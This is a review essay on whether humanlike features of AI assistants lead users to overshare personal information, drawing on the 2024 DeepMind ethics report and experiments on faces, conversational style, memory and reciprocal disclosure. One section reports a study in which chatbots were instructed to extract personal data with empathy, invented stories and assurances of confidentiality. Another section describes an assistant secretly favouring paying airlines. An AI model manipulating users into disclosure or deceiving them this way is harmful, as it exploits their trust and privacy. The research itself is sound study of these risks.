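# Humanlike AI assistants and users' oversharing of personal information

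## The concern and the argument behind it

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Many have humanlike features, such as a name, a voice, a warm manner or a habit of saying "I". People tell these programs a good deal about themselves, and the company behind the assistant usually receives what they say. Some AI ethics researchers suspect that humanlike features draw people into self-disclosure (sharing personal information about oneself), and that some of this is oversharing, meaning disclosure that users would not endorse if they considered who receives the information and how it may be used.

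Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) set out this concern at length in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. The report, published in April 2024, has 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so the warning comes largely from inside a company that builds assistants. They define an advanced AI assistant as a software agent that people address in ordinary language and whose job is to plan and carry out series of actions for a user, in one or several areas of life, as the user expects. To book a restaurant, such an assistant might ask about cuisine and location, check the user's calendar for clashes, search the web and fill in the restaurant's form. It needs personal information to do this, so using it requires some disclosure.

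### Humanlike cues

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People mostly do it without deliberation. Gabriel and colleagues draw on the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his co-workers, who give three reasons for it. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use humans as a model to explain other behaviour. They also want to make sense of what goes on around them, and they want company. Anthropomorphism can happen even when people know they are dealing with a machine, as participants did in experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues published in 1994. The participants were still polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them.

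A humanlike cue is a feature of an assistant that invites such attributions. Chapter 10 of the report, on anthropomorphism, lists nineteen in a table. Eight are statements an assistant makes about itself, such as that it is sad to hear the user is unwell or that it used to live in Shanghai. Five concern its relationship with the user, such as calling the user its best friend or bringing up a band the user once mentioned liking. The other six concern outward appearance, such as a human name like Alexa or a realistic voice like Siri's. The band example is unusual because an assistant can produce that cue only from something the user has already disclosed, and the cue may then invite more disclosure.

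Developers add some humanlike cues on purpose, such as a name, an avatar or an icon that suggests someone is typing. Others come from the training data, because a language model learns to predict the next word in text written by people, who write about their childhoods and their feelings. Gabriel and colleagues cite an analysis by Gros, Li and Yu, who found that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data contain remarks that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. Further training that aims to make a model helpful and harmless can add more cues by accident. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) put more weight on intention in *Situating Vulnerability*, where they describe the warmth of current assistants and their memory for earlier conversations as products of design. The origin of a cue affects how hard it is to remove, since a company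 can easily drop a name, but a manner of speaking that runs throughout the training text is likely to be harder to eliminate.

### The argument in four steps

Gabriel and colleagues spread their argument across chapter 10 and chapter 12, which deals with trust, rather than setting it out step by step. Its parts fit together as follows.

1. Humanlike cues make the assistant seem a social partner. Chapter 10 has the passage: a humanlike appearance, behaviour and framing can tacitly lead users beyond practical tasks, until they think of the assistant as someone with whom an emotional connection is possible.
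2. Seeming a social partner builds trust. The kind at issue in chapter 10 is affect-based trust, which rests on feelings of closeness and not on evidence of reliability. Researchers have seen it emerge from repeated dealings with humanlike technologies. Chapter 12 adds that friendliness and familiarity encourage users to believe that an assistant has good intentions towards them, a belief it labels "alignment trust".
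3. Trust draws out disclosure. In chapter 10 the evidence is that users report feeling compelled to reveal things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative. Chapter 12 makes the same link, from excessive trust in an assistant's good intentions to the disclosure of highly sensitive information.
4. Disclosure costs the user control of the data. Under the heading "privacy concerns", chapter 10 describes users who feel safe with a trusted assistant and so hand private data to a corporation, or to some unknown party, without meaning to. They may be unable to withdraw it afterwards. If the developer trains a model on the conversation, pieces of it may resurface in what the model writes. Leaks and blackmail are the gravest outcomes on the chapter's list.

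The second step matters most morally. Gabriel and colleagues count trust that matches a system's real abilities as a proper aim of safe engineering. They object to trust that grows out of a feeling of closeness, because closeness is no evidence about how anyone will handle the data. The feeling is also directed at the assistant, which seems kind, while the developer receives and holds the information.

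Chapter 12 illustrates the gap with medical advice. A user who asks an assistant about an illness may come to expect the commitment that a doctor's professional duties support. Doctors tend to share their patients' goals and follow long-established norms, whereas a developer's other goals may compete with the user's interests. In a more everyday example, a user sees the assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

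The third step can reinforce itself because people tend to reveal something personal after the other party has done so (reciprocal disclosure), and an assistant can produce a personal-sounding remark at any point in a conversation. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that empathetic, non-judgemental or reciprocal replies may lead users to share still more intimate information. Emotional attachment, which they discuss alongside trust, gives the assistant and its makers considerable influence over what the user thinks and feels. People form such attachments even to systems they know are artificial.

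The argument predates 2024. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) warned that users who see a conversational agent as humanlike may trust it as they would a person and reveal private information. It classed the risk as anticipated rather than observed. It also offered a competing explanation for candour, that people may fear less judgement from something that is not human.

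### How far the claim goes

Gabriel and colleagues treat affect-based trust and users' reports of confiding as already observed, but describe the resulting loss of privacy as a possibility. They think anthropomorphic perceptions are unlikely to cause harm on their own, but say they "pave the way" for later harms. Some cues produce a humanlike impression more readily than others, and some impressions lead to no harm at all, so a feature's inclusion in their table does not mean it is harmful. In chapter 12, they say a pupil may work more willingly with an AI tutor that seems friendly, without forming any false belief about what it is. They also acknowledge there that most studies linking humanlikeness to trust took place in controlled environments and need confirming in ordinary use.

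Five of the authors later turned chapter 10 into a conference paper, *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024). The paper keeps the argument and its qualifications, lists the same nineteen cues without the three group headings, and states at the outset that the effects of anthropomorphic AI are often benign. Xu and colleagues similarly write that no single cue is deceptive by itself, but that together the cues invite users to read the exchange as a human relationship. If so, testing one cue at a time could miss their combined effect.

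Gabriel and colleagues also report in Chapter 10 that humanlike robots in healthcare may make patients feel ashamed, and that patients who feel ashamed hold back critical information. They rightly present this as a drawback of humanlike design. It is also a case in which the argument's first step holds but disclosure falls, because people may feel embarrassed in front of a machine that seems humanlike enough to confide in.

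Ethicists have discussed the concern but done little to test it. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 ethics studies of humanlike chatbots. They cite three works, including the 2024 report itself, for the claim that cues of warmth and intimacy increase self-disclosure and create an illusion of safety. None of the three is among the six reviewed studies that contain empirical research. Agreement among ethicists is therefore weak support for step 3. Testing that step requires experiments that vary how humanlike a chatbot is and record what people reveal to it.

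### What the privacy chapter adds

In chapter 13, on privacy, Gabriel and colleagues explain why the fourth step is a loss and how it can happen. They do not argue there that humanlike cues lead users to disclose more.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the account of privacy known as contextual integrity in the early 2000s. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the context in which a person gave it. An older view treats information as either private or public, and privacy as lost when someone else sees what is private. Under contextual integrity, it matters who receives the information. An employee's privacy is invaded if co-workers learn their medical history, but not necessarily if a medical team does, even if the employee has never met anyone on the team.

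Two of the routes concern what developers do with conversations. Developers' interest in reusing what users say to train models or improve other products conflicts with users' interest in having their words used only for the purpose they shared them for. Personalised assistants may also store memories of past interactions. If the memories are on a company's server, the user depends on the company to keep them safe, and a court may order the company to hand them over. If they are on the user's own device, anyone who exploits an unpatched flaw or gets hold of the device can access them.

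Chapter 13 also uses the word "oversharing", which can cause confusion because there it means an assistant revealing information to an outside party that it should have kept back. For example, two assistants are negotiating over a restaurant for their users, and one mentions that the place must be within walking distance of a sexual health clinic because its user's partner has an appointment there just beforehand. Gabriel and colleagues pair this with "undersharing", as when an assistant detects that its user has collapsed but fails to give the emergency services the user's location and medical history.

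The concern about humanlike cues, by contrast, is that the user will share too much with the assistant, and so with the company behind it. Either failure can happen without the other. A curt, machinelike assistant might leak a calendar entry to a stranger, and a charming one might coax out secrets that it never repeats to outsiders. Better judgement about what to tell third parties would have stopped the assistant from mentioning the clinic in the restaurant negotiation, but it would not have changed what the user had already told the assistant.

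### A health problem, told to a doctor and to a company

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) lists the five things that define a privacy norm on Nissenbaum's account: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the rule under which it is shared. Suppose a man tells a friendly assistant that he has been drinking every evening for a year and that his hands now shake in the mornings. He is both the sender and the subject, and the information is about his health. If the recipient were his doctor, the rule would be medical confidentiality, under which the doctor uses what he says to treat him and does not pass it to strangers.

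If the man tells an AI assistant what he told his doctor, with the same norm in mind, the recipient is the company that runs the assistant. The duties of the medical profession do not bind a software company merely because someone has confided in its product. The company may keep the conversation or train a model on it. Either would violate the terms on which he gave the information, even though he typed it himself and nobody stole it.

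Humanlike cues can affect what kind of conversation a user feels they are having. When an assistant gently asks how long a problem has been going on, the exchange feels like a consultation, and the user talks as they would in one. Chapter 13 does not explicitly connect humanlike cues to disclosure, but Register and colleagues do. They suggest that humanlike features may increase what people willingly tell an assistant, and that other parties, such as the technology company, may then have access to it. Their prediction is tentative because discomfort with humanlike machines sometimes makes people say less.

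Much of what the man says is not oversharing. To find out whether he can safely stop drinking all at once, he has to mention how much he drinks, how long he has been drinking and the shaking. He might well do so even while thinking about the company behind the assistant, and leaving these details out would get him worse advice. But suppose the conversation goes kindly, and he adds the name of his employer and then that his wife has been making excuses for him. The answer to his question depends on neither detail. The second is also about his wife, who may never have used the assistant, and under contextual integrity her privacy matters as much as his. These added details are oversharing if he would rather have left them out when thinking about the company behind the assistant.

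Oversharing is hard to measure because neither the intimacy of a detail nor the practical need for it is a fully reliable test. The shaking hands are more intimate than the employer's name, so intimacy alone can't identify oversharing. The story about his wife may have served no practical need, but he may have told it because he wanted someone to hear it, and he may stand by that choice knowing exactly where the words went. Studies of self-disclosure measure how much people disclose (breadth) and how intimate it is (depth). A study in which people tell a humanlike chatbot more, or more intimate, things is relevant to the third step of the argument. To show oversharing, the researchers would also have to find out whether participants still endorsed what they had said once they knew who would receive it and for what purpose.

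## Experiments that make a chatbot more or less humanlike

To test the first three steps, researchers build versions of a chatbot that differ in some humanlike cue, randomly assign people to the versions and compare the results. They have tested chatbots that talk about themselves, have faces, use different conversational styles or claim to remember the user. These experiments are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some researchers count or score what people actually typed. Others ask how willing people would be to share something, or how comfortable they felt, which doesn't measure actual disclosure. The type of information also matters, because naming favourite films has little effect on a person's privacy.

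### Chatbots that talk about themselves

The idea that a machine can prompt reciprocal disclosure predates today's language models. Youngme Moon reported in 2000 that people revealed more to a computer after it had revealed something to them, and Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues found a similar effect with a chatbot in *"I Hear You, I Feel You"* (2020). In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), Oh, Jung and colleagues cite both results but point out that the benefits depend on whether the machine's remarks are relevant and appropriate. Earlier researchers had mostly used generic remarks.

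Oh and colleagues tested chatbot characters tailored to each user. Their participants, 170 after exclusions, discussed their own career worries with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About a third used an ordinary chatbot, and another third used one that could add brief remarks such as "I've felt that too". For the rest, the system used a preliminary chat with the user to invent a character who had faced the same worry, and the chatbot played that character. A computer science student anxious about the future, for example, might talk to a junior researcher at an AI start-up.

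People who talked to the invented person reported a closer bond with the chatbot. Oh and colleagues had a language model score the depth of every message to see whether these people also disclosed more. Users gave deep replies 62% of the time when the invented person had disclosed something deep, compared with 25% of the time after its other messages. The generic remarks had no such effect (43% and 45%).

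These percentages compare moments within conversations, not randomly assigned groups. Once a conversation has turned personal, the chatbot and the user may both make deep remarks without either causing the other's. Users of the ordinary chatbot wrote deep replies 38% of the time, even though it hardly ever disclosed anything deep. The invented person may have had more effect on when people opened up than on how much they opened up overall.

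### Faces

In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) expected people to be more guarded with a chatbot that had a human face. They recruited 178 people through social networks, mostly young adults in and around the German-speaking countries. Everyone used the same text chatbot, shown with a stylised photo of a woman, a picture of a robot or no face. Its questions included four open ones about what people liked doing with friends or family, what they disliked most about their looks, what they feared most and why they loved someone. The researchers scored the depth of each answer by looking for features such as shame, concrete details and admissions of failure, and measured breadth by word count.

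The result went against their expectation, but only on the question about fear. People gave deeper answers to the woman's photo than to the robot (r = 0.28) or the faceless chatbot (r = 0.21). By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Their answers were also longer, by similar margins. The face made no detectable difference on the question about looks, which is arguably just as sensitive. Four questions, two measures and three pairs of designs allow 24 comparisons, and about one would reach statistical significance by chance alone. The findings on fear are probably not all due to chance, since they are all in the same direction, but one question is weak evidence for a general claim that faces lead people to disclose more.

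The photo had its largest effect on a different kind of question, about giving up a seat to a stranger. People claimed to have done this more often when they saw the woman's photo than when they saw no face (r = 0.34). Stock and colleagues count this as disclosure, but a more natural reading is that people wanted to look good in front of a face. If so, the photo made their answers more flattering and perhaps less true.

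Other researchers have found that faces reduce disclosure. Chen, Li and Ham (2024) summarise several of these experiments in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*. Pickard and Roster (2020) found that people disclosed more to agents without a face than to agents with a humanlike one. Sah and Peng (2015) found that humanlike pictures on a health website made visitors more conscious of how they appeared to others, which reduced disclosure. Lee and Lee (2023) varied the profile picture of a psychotherapy chatbot and found no significant effect on disclosure, although people liked the chatbot better when the picture was more human.

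Stock and colleagues suggest that the setting explains the disagreement. In most earlier experiments, people spoke aloud under observation, often to an animated face, whereas their participants typed in private to a still picture. This explanation is plausible and would fit the earlier observation that humanlike robots can make patients ashamed. It also means that findings about a small picture beside a text box may not apply to an assistant with a moving face and a voice.

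### Conversational style

The evidence that conversational style matters is stronger, at least for what people say they would do. Chen and colleagues recruited 248 people through a Chinese survey platform, showed them a video of someone asking a chatbot for help with insomnia, and told them to imagine being that person. The chatbot looked like either a cartoon human or a robot, and it wrote in either a humanlike or a mechanical style. The humanlike version opened with "Hello, I'm your service assistant. What can I do for you?" and the mechanical one with "This is a chatbot, and the conversation starts." Participants then rated how willing they would be to share ten kinds of information, including their taste in music, their health and their longest relationship.

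On a seven-point scale, average willingness was 5.2 for the humanlike style and 4.3 for the mechanical one, a medium to large effect. Appearance made no difference overall. The average was lowest, at 4.1, when a human figure used mechanical language, compared with 4.5 when a robot did. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a human figure raises expectations that mechanical language then fails to meet.

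They also asked how secure people thought their information would be. Those who had seen the humanlike style gave higher ratings, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to share. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the argument's whole chain from cue to trust to disclosure. A friendly greeting seems to have made people feel safer about how a company stores data, although it is no evidence of how the company does so.

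Nobody in the experiment disclosed anything to the chatbot, which weakens the conclusion. The scripts also weaken it because they differed in more than humanlikeness. The friendly chatbot promised "targeted advice" while the mechanical one wrote "Please enter a question," so people may have been responding to what looked like better service. Chen and colleagues also summarize a contrary result from Cox and Ooi (2022), who found that a formal style may encourage people to disclose sensitive health matters. If so, a warm style may have the least effect on disclosure when the information is riskiest to share.

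### Memory

Memory is a humanlike cue in a chatbot, because friends remember what people tell them. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested this cue with 127 people in the United States, who talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly companion that would remember the conversation, and to the others as a friendly stranger that would forget it. One session covered hobbies and tastes and the other loneliness and lost relationships, in random order.

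When the first session was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the stranger (5.9 on a seven-point scale) than with the companion (5.2). The difference disappeared when they discussed hobbies first. People who had started with hobbies also enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion than with the stranger (5.7 against 4.8). Some participants said that easy topics had let them get used to the chatbot. One who talked with the companion said they avoided giving names or other identifying details.

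These results describe how participants felt about disclosing. They wrote more to the stranger, an average of 84 words per session against 71, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Cox and colleagues did not read what people had written. Participants who thought chatbots more intelligent felt closer to theirs but wrote fewer words, so closeness and disclosure don't always rise together. Both versions took a human role, so the experiment compares two kinds of relationship, not a humanlike chatbot with a machinelike one. Still, the results count against a simple rule that more familiarity makes people more open.

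The experiment also shows that a chatbot's description of itself may have little to do with what happens to users' data. The researchers logged the messages in both conditions, including the one in which the chatbot presented itself as a stranger and promised to forget. They used the logs only to fix technical problems and count words, but participants could not have known from the conversation that the logs existed.

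### Chatbots instructed to collect personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built chatbots to extract personal information from users, to find out how well a malicious operator might succeed. They combined three freely available language models with four sets of instructions and randomly assigned each participant to one of the resulting 12 chatbots. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and knew only that the researchers wanted to hear about their experience with a chatbot. The analysis covers 502 people.

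The study measured the personal information people actually gave. A program counted the items of personal data in each conversation, using 103 categories, and its results agreed well with a human coder's on a sample of 60 conversations. Zhan and colleagues also compared some participants' answers with records from Prolific, the recruitment platform, and confirmed that 40 people who admitted giving false details had done so.

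| Chatbot | What it did | Personal information collected | Confirmed givers of false details (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted without special instructions | Close to none | 3 |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal data | Most, level with benefit-led | 16 |
| Benefit-led | Helped first, then asked | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Social | Helped and asked, with empathy, relatable stories and assurances of confidentiality | Less than direct and benefit-led, more than ordinary | 4 |

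Zhan and colleagues call the social strategy the clear winner because the social chatbot got information that was more often true, and because people saw less risk in talking to it than to the direct and benefit-led chatbots. Those two chatbots collected significantly more information, but the totals include invented names and ages. If people lied less to the social chatbot, the gap in true information must be smaller than the gap in the raw counts. It is unclear whether the gap closes altogether.

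People found the social chatbot more pleasant. Participants showed discomfort with the questions in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-led one, but none reported any with the social one. One person wrote of the direct version, "I felt like I was being interrogated." A user of the social version compared it to chatting with a friend on a messaging app. But a few people found the social chatbot's relatable stories inauthentic, and one told the chatbot that it was just an AI and didn't need the information.

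The social chatbot was instructed to ask for personal data, while the ordinary one rarely asked. People reveal more when asked, so the gap between the two shouldn't be treated as the effect of humanlikeness. A fairer comparison is between the social and the benefit-led chatbots. Both helped the user and then asked for data, about equally often, but only the social one added empathy and stories. People disclosed less to the social chatbot, though apparently more honestly. This comparison is also confounded, because the social chatbot assured users of confidentiality, which could by itself make them see less risk.

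People were more likely to share personal data when a chatbot asked for it in conversation than when a form did, even when the chatbot wasn't charming. Zhan and colleagues also tested a form that invited people to share personal data in return for a more personalised chat, and 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who used the data-collecting chatbots. Most of what people told the chatbots was fairly ordinary, most often their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned health conditions and income less often.

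The trial also offers a faint hint about oversharing. At the end, Zhan and colleagues told participants the experiment's real purpose and let them withdraw their data. Of the 600 people who completed the survey, 98 were excluded from the analysis, all for failing attention checks, conversing too little or answering carelessly. Few people, if any, seem to have withdrawn. But by then they knew that their words had gone to a university research team, which is easier to accept than sharing them with a company that has its own uses for them, or with a criminal.

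### Seeming human and being trusted

Far more researchers have measured how people feel about humanlike chatbots than what people tell them. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) combined 800 results from 142 papers on text chatbots, with 41,642 participants. Humanlike cues had a small positive effect of about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.36, 95% CI 0.27 to 0.44). This average pools attitudes, perceptions, emotions, rapport, trust and behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how much more people disclose. Klein also found that the size of the effect varied with the circumstances, which is consistent with the experiments on faces.

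Two experiments from 2026 tested the link between seeming human and being trusted, though neither measured disclosure. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly of student age, talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. Going from the least to the most warmth raised humanlikeness ratings by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no significant effect on them. Trust rose by 2.3 points with competence but only 0.6 with warmth.

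The other participants met chatbots that varied in empathy. People rated a chatbot that seemed to share the user's feelings as more human but no more trustworthy. They rated one that seemed to understand those feelings about half a point higher on trust. These results strongly support the claim that cues make a chatbot seem human, but give weaker support to the claim that seeming human makes people trust it. Warmth adds some trust beyond what the quality of the answers justifies, but competence matters much more. Kadambi and colleagues asked about trust in general, and someone may trust a chatbot's account of biology without wanting to tell it about their marriage.

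Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, gave 193 Korean students a short session with an AI counsellor called Cure, pictured as either a woman or a faceless robotic device. Cure presented its material as plain fact, as something other people had told it, or as a painful experience of its own. When Cure had the woman's photo, students felt the most intimacy if it described what it called its own pain (4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 2.9 for plain facts). When it had the robotic picture, they felt the most intimacy if it passed on other people's experiences (4.2), and less if it claimed the pain as its own (3.5). Trust followed a similar but weaker pattern.

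Jang and colleagues think that people accept talk of deep feelings from something that looks human but find it jarring from an obvious machine. The peak for the robotic picture warrants caution because it occurred in the one group from which the researchers had removed 21 responses, after an unusual number arrived within a short period. Participants also rated the counsellor with the robotic picture as more humanlike overall than the one with the photo, so a human face doesn't reliably make a chatbot seem more human. The students could only reply by clicking on prewritten answers, so they couldn't disclose anything of their own. Their trust ratings concerned Cure's skill as a counsellor, not what would happen to information they shared.

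People can also disclose more to a chatbot without trusting it more. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which a human name and introduction led people to open up more, although they did not rate the chatbot as significantly more trustworthy. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, people trusted the direct chatbot less than the social one but gave it more information. Trust may therefore affect whether people answer truthfully more than whether they answer at all.

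## Other reasons people confide in chatbots

Even if humanlike cues prompt some disclosure, people may confide in assistants mostly for other reasons. They may speak freely because a machine can't think less of them. They may also be answering the assistant's questions, or giving it the details it needs to help. If these reasons explain most of what users reveal, people would tell a less humanlike assistant nearly as much.

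### Freedom from judgement

People told computers embarrassing things even when the computer was little more than an electronic form. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, who found that people disclosed more in computerised assessments than in traditional ones. The effect was strongest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised matters. Weisband and Kiesler thought people felt safe from criticism and had the impression that their answers "disappear" into the computer.

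Gratch and colleagues tested whether the same holds when the computer has a human appearance. Participants had a spoken health-screening interview with an on-screen animated woman designed to build rapport. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told the others that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a person controlled her in some sessions and software in the rest. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and less effort to make a good impression. Who actually controlled her made no difference to either.

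These were questionnaire answers, and the analysis covered only 154 of the 239 people recruited, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who was mistaken about who was supposed to be in control. But Lucas also led a study of what people said in such interviews. According to USC Today, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was following the conversation.

The results support only part of the objection. Both groups in the experiment by Gratch and colleagues met the same attentive interviewer, so the experiment doesn't show that a less humanlike interviewer would have put people more at ease. The thought of a stranger watching from another room seems to have held people back. Gratch and colleagues suggest that rapport without a human observer may encourage more honesty than either a plain form or a real person.

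They also describe a survey technique relevant to privacy, in which the interviewer asks a question and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, although they know that somebody will eventually read their answers. Respondents seem to guard more against the person in front of them than against a later reader, which is the position of a company that stores conversations.

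Some people also believe that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people, a rule of thumb called the machine heuristic. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people make airline reservations and found them more willing to reveal credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. The type of agent made no difference to people who did not believe in the heuristic, Sundar told Penn State. He suggested that believers may assume machines won't gossip or try to misuse their information, and warned that the people who run the machines could exploit this belief.

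The believers trusted the machine because it was a machine. This counts against the argument's first two steps, which say that people trust the assistant because it seems like a social partner. The concern in the fourth step remains, because the belief that machines don't gossip is as poor a guide to a company's conduct as a feeling of friendship. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) mentions a similar result from Wang and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to either a person or an AI assistant.

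### The same partner, labelled human or machine

Experiments that change only whether people are told their partner is a human or a machine give little support to the idea that freedom from judgement is the main reason for candour. If it were, people should open up more when they are told that their partner is a machine.

*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) is the original paper on the experiment with a human name and introduction. Each of the 22 participants talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots, as PsyPost reports. However, their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotion, and they rated D12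 as friendlier.

The ratings in this experiment suggest that disclosure can rise without a matching rise in trust. If so, the argument's third step describes at best one of several routes to disclosure. People may, for example, give fuller answers out of habit to anything presented as a person, which would fit the argument's first step without involving the second. But with only 22 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in trust.

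A larger study, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), gave a different result. It consisted of two overlapping experiments with 492 students in Germany. After answering each question, such as one about their most treasured memory, the students read a partner's answer to the same question. Real students had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and a language model playing fictional students had written the rest.

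The second experiment compared 170 people who believed their partner was an AI with 164 who believed it was human. Those who believed it was an AI felt less close to their partner (3.7 against 4.2 on a nine-point scale) and wrote about 8% less. But self-disclosure, measured as the share of people's words that concerned themselves, their emotions or their social lives, was practically the same in both groups (p = 0.82).

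Counting words is a crude way to measure disclosure, since a remark about a cheerful friend can score as high as a confession. Everyone also answered the same intimate questions, which limited how much the label could affect their answers. Kleinert and colleagues planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but they dropped the analysis because nearly half the participants handed over the maximum, so the experiment can't show what happened to trust.

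Their first experiment offers some support for reciprocal disclosure. All participants believed they were talking to a human. When the questions were intimate, the language model's answers were more self-disclosing than the real students' answers, and people who read the model's answers disclosed slightly more in return (34.8 against 33.3 on the word measure). The difference was barely significant, and it comes from six fictional partners and six real ones. But the researchers assigned people to partners at random, so this is better evidence of cause than the link Oh and colleagues found between deep remarks within a conversation.

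In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled studies that compared human partners with chatbots, virtual humans or robots that performed equally well. Across the nine studies that measured self-disclosure, the average difference was close to zero (g = 0.03, 95% CI −0.16 to 0.21). Trust ratings did not differ significantly, though the evidence cannot rule out slightly lower trust in machines. People did find the artificial partners less likeable, less competent and less socially present.

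People can then, it seems, disclose as much to a partner that feels less like a person. This fits poorly with the argument that people disclose more when a partner feels human. But the average may hide opposing effects, if machines encourage candour by not judging and discourage it by offering less rapport. Zhou and colleagues also compared machines with people, whereas testing the argument requires comparing more humanlike machines with less humanlike ones.

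### Being asked

People sometimes disclose personal information simply because the chatbot asks. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2022) studied conversations with Kuki, a small-talk chatbot that plays an 18-year-old from Leeds. Sixty people, most of them Dutch, each talked to Kuki seven times over three weeks, and the researchers classified what both sides wrote in all 420 conversations. People disclosed more when Kuki asked more questions (β = 0.50), and more intimate questions went with more intimate answers. Kuki's own disclosures had no clear link to the intimacy of people's disclosures, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

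People disclosed about as much to the chatbot Kuki in the first conversation as in the seventh. Disclosure should have increased if it depended on a growing bond. But Kuki relied on scripted strategies and often gave inappropriate replies, so people may not have formed much of a bond with it. A fairer test would use an assistant that can follow a conversation and remember earlier ones.

Croes and colleagues did not control how many questions Kuki asked. Talkative people give a chatbot more to ask about, so some of the link between questions and disclosure may exist because disclosure prompts questions. In a trial by Zhan and colleagues, chatbots instructed to ask for personal data collected far more of it than one that merely chatted, which makes it more likely that questions cause disclosure.

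Follow-up questions can also help make an assistant seem human, because, unlike a form, it can respond to each answer as an interested friend would. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 people, 18 of them about ChatGPT and one about Microsoft's Bing Chat. The Bing user told the chatbot that he missed his brother, who had died, and it asked for his memories. "He wanted to know everything," the man said. He disclosed a lot because the chatbot kept asking, but he also called it "he", and the interview doesn't show how much the questions influenced him apart from his seeing the chatbot as human.

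### Usefulness

Many of the 19 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed said they gave up privacy to get help. All of them were more willing to share information when they thought the assistant could do something useful with it. One woman gave ChatGPT her detailed work history because it needed the details to improve her CV. A man who had shared medical results called giving up privacy for the benefits "a fair game". Another man wanted financial advice but was uncomfortable revealing his household's income, so he got generic answers and gave up. These reasons for sharing don't depend on the assistant being humanlike, and people give similar details to tax software.

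The assistant's manner had not made most of the 19 participants forget about privacy, since 15 had removed or falsified details or had asked only for general advice. Nine justified sharing by saying that other companies or the government already had their information.

Usefulness is harder to separate from humanlikeness when the help is emotional. Zhang and colleagues count emotional support among an assistant's capabilities, so their finding about usefulness covers a sympathetic reply as well as a better CV. Six interviewees treated the assistant as something like a friend, pen pal or therapist. Four of them were also among the eight who accepted privacy risks in return for the benefits, including the man who called the exchange fair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that humanlike interaction encouraged sensitive disclosures. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group using a less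 humanlike assistant.

Trading personal information for a chatbot's help is fair only if users know the risks. Zhang and colleagues explained to 16 interviewees that language models can memorise training data, including users' conversations, and repeat it to others. Most remained unconcerned, often because they thought they had shared nothing sensitive, but three said they might change what they share. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 US adults, found more unease. Among respondents, 58% were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations, and 53% did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots' makers do so by default. DuckDuckGo sells privacy tools and has an interest in such results. The 58% also doesn't measure oversharing, because people can be uncomfortable with this training without regretting what they shared.

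In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied what people had typed to chatbots, rather than what they were willing to report in interviews and surveys. They analysed 5,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a collection whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Software detected identifying details, such as names and email addresses, in 48% of translation tasks and 16% of code-editing tasks. Someone who pastes in an email for translation also pastes in the names it contains, and programmers had left access keys for online services in their code. Zhang and colleagues, who read 200 shared ChatGPT conversations in addition to their interviews, found two phone numbers in code that ChatGPT could have fixed without them. Including such details is oversharing if the user would have removed them on reflection, but inattention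 explains it better than affection for the assistant.

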